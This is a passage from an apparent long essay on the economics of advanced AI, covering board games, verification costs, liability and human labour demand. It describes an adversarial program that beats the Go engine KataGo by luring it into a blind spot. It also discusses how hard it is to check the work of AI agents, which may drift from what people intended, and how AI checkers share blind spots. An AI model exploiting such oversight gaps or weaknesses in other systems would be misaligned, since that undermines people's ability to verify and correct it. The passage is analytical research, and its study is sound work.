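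Another exception arises when the two sides have different needs. People need food and clean air, so an opponent that needs neither can threaten these supplies without facing the same threat in return. Copies of one AI may also trust each other more easily than many rival governments and companies do. And some prizes, such as a patent, go only to whoever acts first, so copying the winning strategy a month later is useless.

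### Chess after the machines won

Superhuman chess became almost free within about a dozen years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a purpose-built supercomputer that examined around 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human, is now free for anyone to download.

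The formula behind chess ratings has the same form as Tullock's contest. A player's expected score is their share of the two players' combined strength, where every 400 rating points multiply strength by ten. If better training gave every player another 100 points, everyone would play better, but nobody's expected score would change.

Machine help during a game can work differently. In 1998, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games prove little, but simple arithmetic shows how equal help could narrow a gap. If expected scores are proportional to strength, a player with a strength of 3 expects to score 75% against a player with a strength of 1. Doubling both strengths leaves that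 share unchanged, but adding 20 to both makes them 23 and 21 and reduces it to 52%. Equal machine help makes a contest more even when it largely replaces the competitors' own skill, but not when it multiplies that skill.

For some years, chess players working with computers beat computers working alone. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. As the programs improved, people had less to add, and by the late 2010s mixed teams had largely lost their advantage. Correspondence chess still allows computer help and gives players days to think about each move. At the highest level, the great majority of games now end in draws.

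Over-the-board tournaments ban computers, so grandmasters use them beforehand to prepare their opening moves. Everyone has the same programs and expects the move they rank best, so players often look for a slightly worse one that the opponent hasn't studied. In the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve main games, and Carlsen won the faster games that broke the tie. Computers may not be the reason for the draws, since Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov drew 40 of 48 games in their 1984–85 match. But Carlsen and others have taken up a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements, which makes most preparation useless.

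Human chess has kept its audience. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, helped by the pandemic and a popular television drama. But the world championship prize fund fell from $3 million in 1990 to $2.5 million in 2024, a much larger drop after inflation, though some players now also earn money by broadcasting their games online.

### Go after AlphaGo

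In Go, the change from human to machine dominance took only a few years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 the following year. Free programs of superhuman strength soon followed.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured how superhuman AI affected human play in Go in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, comparing each player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's choice. Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman AI arrived. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than new moves had been in the past.

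The players improved together, and every game still had one winner, but the gains were not quite equal. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined about 750,000 moves by professional players. They found that young players improved more than older ones, and that the improvement was greatest early in the game, where memorising a program's choices is most useful. So a tool available to everyone may still change who wins if some people learn more from it.

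Lee retired in 2019 and described AI as an entity that could not be defeated. Shin Jinseo, the leading player of the next generation, earned about 1.4 billion won (over $1 million) in prize money in 2022, roughly as much as Lee earned in his best year, 2014. Far fewer people play Go in Japan than in the past, but the number was already falling decades before AlphaGo.

Even superhuman Go programs have had the kind of blind spot that Weisiger expects in a military AGI. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest free Go programs. The program played badly against people, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into a mistake that a human amateur would notice. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's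 help.

### What board games leave out

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and the rules involve no chance, so a stronger player's small advantages add up over a long game and she wins almost every time. Business and war involve far more luck and secrecy, so a better strategist would win less reliably in them than in chess.

In other ways, games make strategy look less powerful than it may be. The rules are fixed, and each side starts with the same pieces or the same right to place stones. A losing company can change its product, merge with its rival or lobby for a new law. Much of a strategist's skill lies in choosing which contest to enter and finding allies, and a chess player can do neither during a game. Two chess players also cannot make a deal that leaves both better off.

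The incomes of chess and Go players are especially weak evidence about other jobs. Professionals still earn prizes partly because organisers ban computers during play and check for cheating, and because audiences want to watch people. A supermarket can use AI to set its prices, and few of its customers care whether a person set them.

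## Judgement, checking and responsibility when analysis is cheap

The rules of chess define winning, so nobody has to decide what a chess program should aim for. Most other decisions have no scoring rule. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, therefore split a decision into two parts. Prediction supplies missing information about the world. Judgement means working out how much each action would be worth in each situation that might arise. They treated recent progress in AI as a fall in the cost of prediction and asked how this would affect the value of judgement.

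One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent. With invented figures, the payoffs to the bank might be:

| | Payment is genuine | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +$2 | −$100 |
| Refuse | −$5 | $0 |

Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a payment is fraudulent. Approving it then loses $8.20 on average and refusing it loses $4.50, so the bank should refuse. But if honest customers often change banks after a refusal, refusing a genuine payment might cost $50 instead of $5. Refusing would then lose $45 on average, and the bank should approve. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the decision changes because the bank has revised its estimate of what refusing a genuine payment costs.

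But if the model could spot fraud with certainty, the bank would never need to know whether the figure was $5 or $50. Better prediction can therefore make judgement unnecessary. Judgement gains value only if the right action is unclear even to someone who knows what will happen.

### When a forecast makes judgement more valuable

The formal model in the 2019 paper has this feature. Suppose that keeping to one shop is worth 60 to the baker, on whatever scale she uses. A second shop is equally likely to be busy or quiet. A busy one would mean more money and less time with her children, and a quiet one the reverse. She hasn't yet worked out how much she would value either outcome, and thinks 100 and 0 are equally likely for each.

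| What she has | When she opens the shop | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor judgement | Never | 60 |
| A perfect forecast | Never | 60 |
| Judgement | If she would like both outcomes | 70 |
| Both | If she would like the outcome that is coming | 80 |

Without a forecast, judgement helps only if she would be happy with both a busy shop and a quiet one, which happens a quarter of the time. With a forecast, it helps half the time, so the forecast doubles the value of judgement from 10 to 20. The forecast is worth nothing without judgement, because she wouldn't know what to do with it.

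The table ignores the delay that thinking causes, and including it can reverse the result. Someone who thinks slowly gains more from thinking a little faster if she has a forecast. Someone who already thinks quickly may gain more without a forecast, because she may then consider both outcomes instead of one, and extra speed saves her time on each. In this example, the reversal happens when the delay from thinking through one outcome reduces the payoff by less than about 6%.

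Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only people can judge, reasoning that an AI cannot discover a person's preferences. That was reasonable in 2019, but a chatbot can now interview the baker about her children and ambitions and make a decent guess at what she would choose. Even where human judgement does become more valuable, today's experts may not supply it. For example, radiologists could lose the work of reading scans while another doctor decides whether a biopsy is worth the risk.

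Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), further divides judgement into "payoff judgment" (knowing what to do in a given situation) and "opportunity judgment" (noticing that something could be improved). It models work as a series of improvements that ends when the worker can't think of another. A worker with a 50% chance of spotting each further improvement makes one on average, while a worker with a 90% chance makes nine. An AI tool that raises the value of each improvement from $100 to $200 is therefore worth $100 on average to the first worker and $900 to the second.

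In this model, opportunity judgement always gains from better tools. Payoff judgement may not, because people with a good tool may put in so much less effort that their work succeeds less often. The tools also replace skill at carrying out the work, which helps weaker workers most, so under some conditions pay becomes more equal at first and less equal later, when differences in judgement start to dominate. In one experiment, an AI tool helped weaker student debaters make clearer arguments, while stronger debaters improved in credibility and in answering their opponents. Agrawal and colleagues, who cite the experiment, treat clarity as skill in carrying out the work and the other two improvements as judgement. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure judgement separately.

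*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) is less reassuring about experts. In its model, AI can create new knowledge, and human geniuses move to the questions furthest from what is already known, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Routine workers may be displaced completely if AI becomes nearly as efficient as the geniuses.

### Judgement in war

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) applies the theory to armies. It sorts military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the aim is clear. Logistics has both, so machines can take it over. Targeting may have a clear aim but poor data, and a machine that acts on poor data may kill the wrong people. Intelligence work has plenty of data but needs people to say what matters. Strategy and command usually have neither good data nor a clear aim, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think people have the advantage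 there.

If a commander can specify in advance exactly what to do and when, machines can carry out the orders, and decision-making moves up to senior commanders. When circumstances vary too much for this, junior soldiers have to interpret the machine's forecasts on the spot, which takes more education and political sense than before. An enemy will also attack the judgement the machines depend on. It may feed them false data, change the problem they were built to solve, or use disinformation to divide an alliance over what it is fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, conclude that reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

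This argument is convincing about the need for judgement but less convincing about who will provide it. Poor data and unclear aims make decisions hard for people too, so sorting decisions by these conditions shows where machines will struggle, but not that generals will do better. The argument also assumes that AI is a tool for statistical prediction. Models can now generate war aims and arguments for them, though a government would still have to decide whether it wanted those aims.

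### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to learn most of what the earlier models reserve for human judgement. They think the scarce input will instead be verification, meaning checking that work is correct and does what people wanted. Even a manager who knows good work when she sees it can't look at the output of a hundred agents working at once. Their model compares two costs for each task:

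cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to check = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

Computing power keeps growing, so the first cost keeps falling. The second depends on people. A programmer learns within seconds that a program doesn't run, while an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad bet. A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than the human wage, and has an expert check it when the check fits its budget. This gives four zones:

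| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

New mathematical proofs belong in the safe zone. Corporate strategy could fall into the runaway zone, because an agent can produce persuasive plans and good quarterly figures years before anyone can see the real results. Similar failures in the past include thalidomide, which chemists could make before anyone could verify its long-term effects, and the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before 2008.

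The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It can understate the danger from automated work that goes unchecked. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, machines can do 80 cheaply, people can afford to check 50, and only 40 are in both groups. The gap is 30 percentage points, but firms could automate 40 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gap as a rough gauge.

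In the model, the harm from unchecked work equals the amount of work agents do, times the share nobody verifies, times how far the agents have drifted from what people intended. If the agents never drifted, checking would hardly matter. But drift in the model gets worse as the gap widens, so keeping AI in line with human aims takes continuing effort.

Catalini and colleagues set this against Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed*, in which the economy can grow along with its compute once machines do all the bottleneck work. They answer that people will be missed, because much of the unverified output will only look valuable. The two models differ in whether checking is just another kind of work. Restrepo assumes that enough compute could do any job, which would include an auditor's. If that is right, checking stops being a human bottleneck. Otherwise, his economy can't grow as he describes.

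### Where future checkers come from

People usually learn to check work by doing it. A junior lawyer drafts routine contracts for years and finds out what goes wrong in them. If AI drafts the contracts, the firm saves her salary now but may have no experienced lawyer to check the AI's contracts later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, a profession's experience settles at

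experience = (routine work + deliberate practice) / share of experience lost each year

Suppose a profession gains 8 units of experience a year from routine work and 2 from practice, and loses 10% of its accumulated experience a year as people retire and forget. The total settles at 100. If AI takes three-quarters of the routine work, the total eventually falls to 40, and at the same wage each check costs two and a half times as much. The profession still has 89 units after two years and 70 after seven, so firms that stopped hiring juniors would hardly notice at first. To get back to 100, the profession would need to quadruple its practice.

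There is some early evidence that the loop is breaking. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The falls were concentrated in jobs where people used AI mainly to automate work, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where AI assisted people. Matthew Beane found that trainees in robotic surgery had to learn essential skills outside their official training. Neither result shows that checking has got worse, but by the arithmetic above, any decline would take years to appear.

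AI can also teach. Young Go players learned more from superhuman programs than older players did, and Catalini and colleagues hope that simulated cases will replace some of the lost apprenticeship. They see a limit, because if a simulation could reproduce every problem in a job, a machine could also learn the job from it.

Experienced checkers face a related problem, the "codifier's curse". Each correction an expert makes to an AI's work becomes training data for the next model. An expert could refuse to supply this data, but a competitor would probably supply it for the fee.

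### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues conclude that checking will stay scarce largely because of how they set up the two costs. They include computing power in the cost to automate but not in the cost to check, so it follows almost immediately that more computing lets machines do everything while people can't keep up with the checking. Their definition of human checking also supports the conclusion. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, they count it as execution, so whatever is still called verification is hard for machines by definition. Somebody choosing a career would want to know how much verification will remain, but the model can't be used to estimate that.

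The formula's treatment of time is also debatable. It doubles the cost of a check if the outcome takes twice as long to appear, on the grounds that the expert remains liable while she waits. But an expert who vouches for a ten-year plan can do other work during those ten years, and an insurer can pool thousands of such risks. Long-term work may therefore be cheaper to underwrite than the formula suggests.

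The model also assumes that automation pushes juniors out of routine work and that errors become much more serious when AI checks AI. These assumptions imply that losing junior work makes later checking more expensive, and that making firms pay for the harm they cause increases the amount of checking. Both results seem sound and would probably hold in a less pessimistic version of the model.

### When good-looking judgement is cheap

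Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, thinks that judgement is, in one sense, no longer scarce. A model that ranks job applicants, reviews a scientific paper or certifies a compliance report produces what looks like competent judgement at almost no cost. Courts, universities and licensing bodies exist to produce judgements that people accept, so they now compete with these models.

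Lovén expects four other things to become scarce. The first is a verified signal, a claim that somebody has tested or reproduced rather than merely approved. The second is authentic provenance, a record of which model, data and human decisions produced a piece of work. The third is legitimacy, the social authority that makes people accept a judgement as binding. The fourth is "integration capacity", the amount of AI judgement that an institution can absorb before the people it serves stop trusting it. Lovén suggests measuring it by how many people choose a human-only service when an institution offers one. The essay presents no original data, and integration capacity in particular is still a hypothesis.

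There is good evidence for the loss of signals, however. *Making Talk Cheap* (Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, 2025) used a language model to measure how closely applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, were tailored to each job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before tools like ChatGPT arrived, but not afterwards.

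Before AI, a tailored cover letter was informative because it took effort to write. Suppose a job is worth $10 to an applicant, and writing a convincing letter takes effort worth $5 to a capable worker and $20 to a less capable one. Only the capable worker writes one, so the employer can infer that the sender is capable. If AI reduces the effort to 10 cents' worth for both, everyone sends a convincing letter and the employer learns nothing from it, even though the average letter has improved.

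Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models. The change in what employers would pay for, by contrast, comes directly from their choices. Employers may find other signals of ability, such as paid trials, but those cost more than reading a letter.

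The same could happen to advice. A long, well-argued report used to be some evidence that a consultant had spent weeks on the problem. It no longer is, which makes it even harder for buyers to recognise good strategy.

### Evaluation without authority

If AI can evaluate work as cheaply as it produces it, it might restore some of the lost information. TypeSafe AI sells a model called Jev that returns scores and decisions with probabilities instead of text, so that other software can act on them directly. The company named it after Jevons, expecting people to use far more decisions if they became cheaper. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) treats this as a hypothesis and asks what would still be scarce if it came true.

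His answer separates four activities, which a bank considering a loan to the baker would carry out as follows:

- Prediction estimates the chance that she will repay.
- Evaluation checks whether her application meets the bank's lending rules.
- Organisational judgement decides whether those rules are the right ones for a bakery whose street is about to close for roadworks.
- Authorisation commits the bank's money.

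Jev and similar systems mainly cut the cost of the second. That might even create work for people. Suppose the bank's staff check 1,000 of its 10,000 loans each year, and 5% raise a problem that needs discussion, which makes 50 cases. If a machine checks all 10,000 and only 1% raise such a problem, staff have 100 cases to discuss. If less than 0.5% did, staff would have fewer than the original 50.

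More evaluation also can't restore missing information. If a summary of the baker's application leaves out the roadworks, it could pass a hundred checks against the lending rules without anyone learning about the roadworks. Hill points out that software settings can shift authority unannounced. If the software approves every loan it scores at 90% confidence or higher and passes the rest to a manager, whoever set that threshold has decided which loans the manager will see.

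This makes the theories easier to reconcile. Lovén can be right that ranking and certifying now take little effort, and Agrawal and colleagues can be right that deciding what outcomes are worth has become more valuable, because they use "judgement" for different activities. Hill doesn't claim that people must keep the last two. An organisation could let software adjust some of the lending rules, and it can authorise a whole class of loans in advance through a policy.

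### Can AI check AI?

The obvious objection is that AI can do the checking, as it already does in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how persuasive the proof is or whether a person could follow it. When a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a proof checker went through every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. People do have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

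Few other subjects have anything like a proof checker. For an essay, a diagnosis or a business plan, the checker is usually another language model, which learned from much the same text and may find the same mistakes convincing. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports and 100 contain a serious error. Each AI checker catches 90% of the errors it is able to see. In the second case below, half of the errors are ones that all these models miss:

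| Number of AI checkers | Errors left if the checkers err independently | Errors left if they share blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 55 |
| 2 | 1 | 51 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 |

One checker is worth having in either case, since it removes at least 45 errors for very little money. The second and third are almost useless if the checkers share blind spots. The greater danger is that a firm with three checkers believes its reports have no errors left when they have 50, and takes risks it would have avoided with unchecked reports. A person who catches only 60% of errors, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the machines', would cut the 55 errors left by one AI checker to 22.

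Shared errors are common in practice. Hill cites an experiment by Kohli (2026) in which nine frontier models from seven families judged questions about natural language, such as whether one statement follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. If their errors follow the formula given earlier for correlated decisions, the correlation is about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would provide only as much information as 2.3 independent ones. The result could be better or worse on tasks that Kohli did not test.

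Human checkers aren't independent either, since they go to the same universities and read the same textbooks. They also make mistakes. In the physics test described earlier, specialists at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong in several cases where it was right. So Catalini and colleagues go too far in assuming a large penalty whenever AI does the checking. The penalty depends on how much the checker's errors overlap with the worker's, and a firm can reduce the overlap by giving the checker different evidence. For example, a second model that only rereads the baker's market study may repeat the study's mistakes, but it can detect them if it also has the till receipts from her market stall.

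Checking therefore seems likely to become easy one subject at a time, as people find tests that don't depend on a model's evaluation. This should happen late for strategy, because the decisive evidence may take years to arrive or may concern an option nobody tried.

### Paying for mistakes

Someone also has to bear the loss when an error gets through. Suppose that one AI-written market study in 50 contains an error that costs the buyer $50,000, for an average loss of $1,000 a study. An expert could check each study for $300 and catch the error. If the seller has to pay for all the harm, it will buy the check. If it expects to pay for only 5%, a $300 check saves it an average of $50, so it will sell the study unchecked. Buyers could insist on a check, but they would need to be able to tell whether it had been done.

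Catalini and colleagues argue on similar grounds that firms will check too little unless the law makes them liable. Where firms are liable, they expect AI companies to compete less on what their agents can do and more on which results they can afford to guarantee. Guaranteeing results requires money in reserve and good records of past failures. This favours large firms, so a few companies may underwrite most high-stakes work. Provenance records would help smaller firms by making it cheaper to show how they did the work.

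The reserves behind such guarantees are scarce because a million dollars set aside for one set of possible claims can't fully cover a second set that might fall due at the same time. Using many copies of one model makes the shortage worse, because a single flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once. But this scarcity has little to do with human ability, and an AI could run the insurance company.

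### Responsibility by law and by nature

Some responsibility is scarce because the law reserves it for certain people. As Lovén notes, a patient still needs a licensed physician for a prescription, and a bridge still needs a licensed engineer's signature, even if a model did most of the work. The limited number of licence holders keeps the price up while the cost of the work collapses. Lovén thinks this is politically unstable, and legislators could end it. They could license AI systems or let each professional answer for far more work. They could also make licence holders strictly liable for whatever the AI produced, which would make it clearer what a signature means.

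People can sign more AI-written reports than they can read carefully. An engineer who signs 200 in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The law may treat her as responsible for all of them, but she can't have understood them. Hill cites work by Madeleine Elish on how blame can shift from complex automated systems to the people operating them. A rule that keeps a human in charge may therefore provide someone to blame without making the reports any safer.

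Other limits would remain even if the law changed. One person can understand only so many decisions in a day, so if being responsible for a decision includes understanding it, responsibility will be scarce as long as people hold it. Only the baker can decide what she wants from her life. An AI may predict her answer well enough that she lets it handle most choices, as people already do with a trusted accountant, but whether its prediction is right still depends on what she would want. She may also need to run a second shop for years before she knows whether she wants it.

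It is less clear whether an AI could acquire legitimacy. A parliament could pass a law making an AI's criminal sentences valid, but it could not make the public accept them. Lovén describes legitimacy as a stock that institutions build up when their decisions prove sound and use up when they issue decisions that nobody has properly examined. On that account, an AI court with a long record of fair decisions could earn acceptance, perhaps more than some human courts have now. But people might still refuse to be judged by a machine, however good its record, much as some buyers pay extra for handmade goods.

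## What people may still pay people for, and who owns the rest

Starbucks spent years trying to serve coffee with more machines and fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay, and the company is now hiring more baristas per shop. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas takes this as an early sign of what will happen when machines can make almost everything, though the evidence is mixed because better seats don't require more baristas. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as handmade clothes, live music, and much of teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He expects spending and jobs to move to this sector, as they once moved out of farming.

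### Why richer people might spend more on each other

In 1900, about 40% of American workers farmed. Less than 2% do now, although farms produce far more food. Food became cheaper, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services.

A household whose food bill halves might buy more services for two reasons. Services now cost more relative to food, which changes how the household divides its money (the price effect). The household can also afford more of everything, and people want different things as they get richer (the income effect). Imas reports that Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated in 2021 that income effects explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors.

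Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on things machines could make and $10,000 on things it wants from people. If machine-made things halve in price, the household can buy everything it bought before and have $20,000 left. If it spends $12,000 of that on people and the other $8,000 on machine-made things, it gets 40% more of those things than before, but their share of its budget falls from 80% to 56%.

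Spending by rich households fits this pattern. In a 2022 survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on things that take a lot of labour to produce.

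But people who bought more services over the past century usually had no choice but to buy them from other people. Someone who pays for a haircut may want the barber's company or may just want shorter hair, and we can't tell which from the historical figures.

### Experiments on exclusivity and human work

Imas thinks demand for human work will be hard to satisfy because people want what others want and can't have. He and Kristof Madarasz tested this desire by telling participants that a random subset of them would have no chance to get a product. Participants were then willing to pay about twice as much for it. They were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone, and they couldn't infer anything about the product's quality from a random exclusion.

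With Graelin Mandel, Imas then had people bid for physical art prints. The researchers varied what they told bidders about AI's part in the work and the number of copies. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas concludes that people assume anything made with AI could always be reproduced. He described the result differently in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, saying that AI prints were worth no more as a single copy than as one of 500, but in both accounts human work gained more from being unique.

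The first experiment supports his argument less strongly than the second. It found that people like having what others lack, and a house on a private beach would satisfy that wish just as well as a hand-stitched suit would.

Other studies of creative work give a mixed picture:

- Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran an experiment with 654 people. Those who believed that AI had written a story rated it lower, but they were willing to pay just as much.
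- People valued art 62% less when it carried an AI label, in one exercise described by Columbia Business School. But a "human-made" label raised a work's value only when AI-labelled work appeared beside it.
- Listeners enjoy AI-generated music, and even prefer it, until they learn where it came from, according to ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026).

Listeners can't hear the difference, so a musician's extra pay may depend on honest labels. All these studies also concern art and writing, which are a small part of what people buy. Nobody has run the equivalent of the print auction for nurses or teachers, who matter far more to Imas's argument. He counts nearly 50 million Americans working in the broad sectors he has in mind.

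### How labour's share can fall while the sector grows

Labour's share of income, the part paid to people for their work, has been around 60% for a long time. Imas claims that jobs will move into the relational sector, and that this sector will be large enough to keep labour's share well above zero, though he doesn't claim it will stay around 60%.

Suppose an economy's total income grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 15%. Workers as a group then earn 150 instead of 60, and the owners of machines, land and companies earn 850 instead of 40. Workers can buy more, but they have far less influence over what the economy produces. Restrepo's model also has higher average wages and a shrinking labour share, but there the share shrinks towards zero.

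### The Mongolian economist

Phil Trammell expects labour's share to approach zero in the long run. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he begins by showing how it could instead rise to 100%, even if people care only a little about human work. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the amount of human-provided goods, and suppose that

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

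Machines alone can bring this person almost to 10, and people can add at most 1. But the supply of people is limited, so L stays fixed while K grows. Each extra machine-made good is worth less than the last, and eventually its value falls by more than half whenever K doubles. From then on, total spending on machine-made goods shrinks.

Trammell's objection is that K won't consist of more and more of the same things. The table shows what happens if L stays at 1 and the only machine-made goods are those that exist today, and what happens if inventors add a new and equally attractive kind of good for each extra unit of K:

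| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on people, same goods | Share of spending on people, new kinds of goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. Hardly anyone there sings for a living, but the economist predicts that singers will one day earn nearly all income. He reasons that Mongolians will get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until they have enough of them, while a song will always need a singer. A thousand years later, singers' share of total spending is still close to zero, because people invented new goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

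Something similar happened to Coca-Cola. Its original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, even though nobody else can make it and Americans now drink much more soda. Rivals kept inventing new drinks rather than flooding the market with one alternative.

Demand for services performed by people may also fall because they take up customers' time. A concert takes an evening even if the ticket is free, so people may turn concerts down as other ways to spend an evening improve. Trammell thinks most people would choose a driverless taxi over one with a driver at any price, once the driverless one includes a robot to carry the bags.

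Another reason to expect workers' share to be low is that the rich tend to invest their money rather than spend it. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, as Patel points out, but most of his wealth is in Meta stock, and he would rather have Meta build data centres than pay him dividends. If machines can build the data centres, that money won't go to workers. People who keep reinvesting will also own a growing part of everything, so their preferences will matter more over time. In the past, their heirs often interrupted this growth by squandering the money or giving it away.

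Imas replies that doctors are a better comparison than singers and dancers. A doctor spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. If machines took over everything except telling patients what is wrong and supporting them, the doctor would still have a job as long as patients would pay more to have a person do that. He also thinks craftsmen declined because most households were poor enough to prefer cheap machine-made chairs, and that richer households may go back to handmade ones.

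The second point has a weakness, which Trammell raised in a comment on Imas's essay. Rich people have probably always spent more on human performers than poor people have, at least since the Dark Ages. Average incomes have since grown hundreds of times over, yet the share spent on performers is still about zero. A comparison of rich and poor in one year shows how people with different budgets choose among the same goods, but economic growth also changes the goods. Hubmer's own study found that labour's share in the United States has fallen in recent decades, despite richer people's taste for labour-intensive things, because new technology found more uses for machines. (Imas notes that some economists attribute the fall to changes in accounting.)

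Another objection to Trammell's examples is that a soda is easy to replace because it offers little beyond its taste and name, while a child's attachment to a teacher may be much harder to replace. Trammell grants that even a huge effort might fail to produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. But a few highly paid stars could keep labour's share of income above zero without helping anyone else.

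### What to measure

Imas wants economists to find out how much people would pay to have a human do one task when machines do all the others. Researchers would offer customers versions of a service that differ in price and in which tasks a person does, then use the customers' choices to estimate how much they value having a person do each task.

In a medical visit, the human task might be a 15-minute talk about the diagnosis. If patients would pay $30 extra to have that talk with a doctor, it could support up to $120 an hour in pay, compared with at most $12 an hour if they would pay only $3 extra. Customers in a test of this should spend real money, because readers in Abel and Johnson's study rated AI writing lower but didn't offer less for it.

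One round of such tests would show how large the relational sector could be with today's goods and incomes, but it wouldn't settle the argument with Trammell, because researchers can't ask people about goods that don't exist yet. They would need to repeat the tests for years as machine services improve, with customers at different income levels. The evidence would favour Imas if people pay more for the human task as they get richer and keep paying when a better machine version appears, and Trammell if the extra payment shrinks with each new kind of machine service.

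### When money can copy talent

The example of the household with $20,000 to spare assumes that the household kept its income. If the machines that made its shopping cheaper had also taken its jobs, it would have had nothing to spend on haircuts or lessons. Readers of Imas's essay raised this problem in the comments. His earlier work suggests that total demand would probably hold up. The economy would shrink only if the owners of machines reached a firm limit on what they wanted to buy and also refused to invest the rest. But an economy can grow very fast while people who own nothing get none of the growth.

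Rudolf Laine thinks ownership will matter much more after AGI than it does now, because money will buy results more directly. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that money can easily buy a factory today but has trouble buying talent. Talent is scarce, investors who lack it in a field can't easily recognise it in others, and the most gifted people often care about something other than money. Venture capitalists therefore pay high prices for a share in the work of a few founders, who sometimes beat companies with thousands of times their funds.

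If the best researcher is an AI, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a copy. The copy has no artistic vision to defend and won't leave to start a rival firm. An investor could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without any human founders. A clever person with no money would then lose the advantage that used to make up for being poor. Similarly, in Tullock's contest, lowering the cost of effort equally for both sides leaves the richer side as likely to win as before.

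Suppose a baker can compete with a supermarket chain because she makes better bread. If the chain can rent AI with equal skill for every branch, she has to compete on locations, ovens and advertising, and the chain can buy more of all three. She keeps an advantage only if her customers care that she is the one baking, which would put her in Imas's relational sector.

Being able to copy AIs doesn't make good judgement easier to recognise, so some talent may stay hard to buy for a while. But once one buyer has found an AI that works well, others can use the same one, which they can't do with a human founder. The advantage of money also depends on how much a better or larger team of AIs adds. Where extra intelligence soon stops helping much, a person with a cheap model could still do nearly as well as a billionaire.

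Drago and Laine fear a society that stops changing, where someone is important because an uncle worked at OpenAI. They doubt that politics will reduce inequality, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

### The intelligence curse

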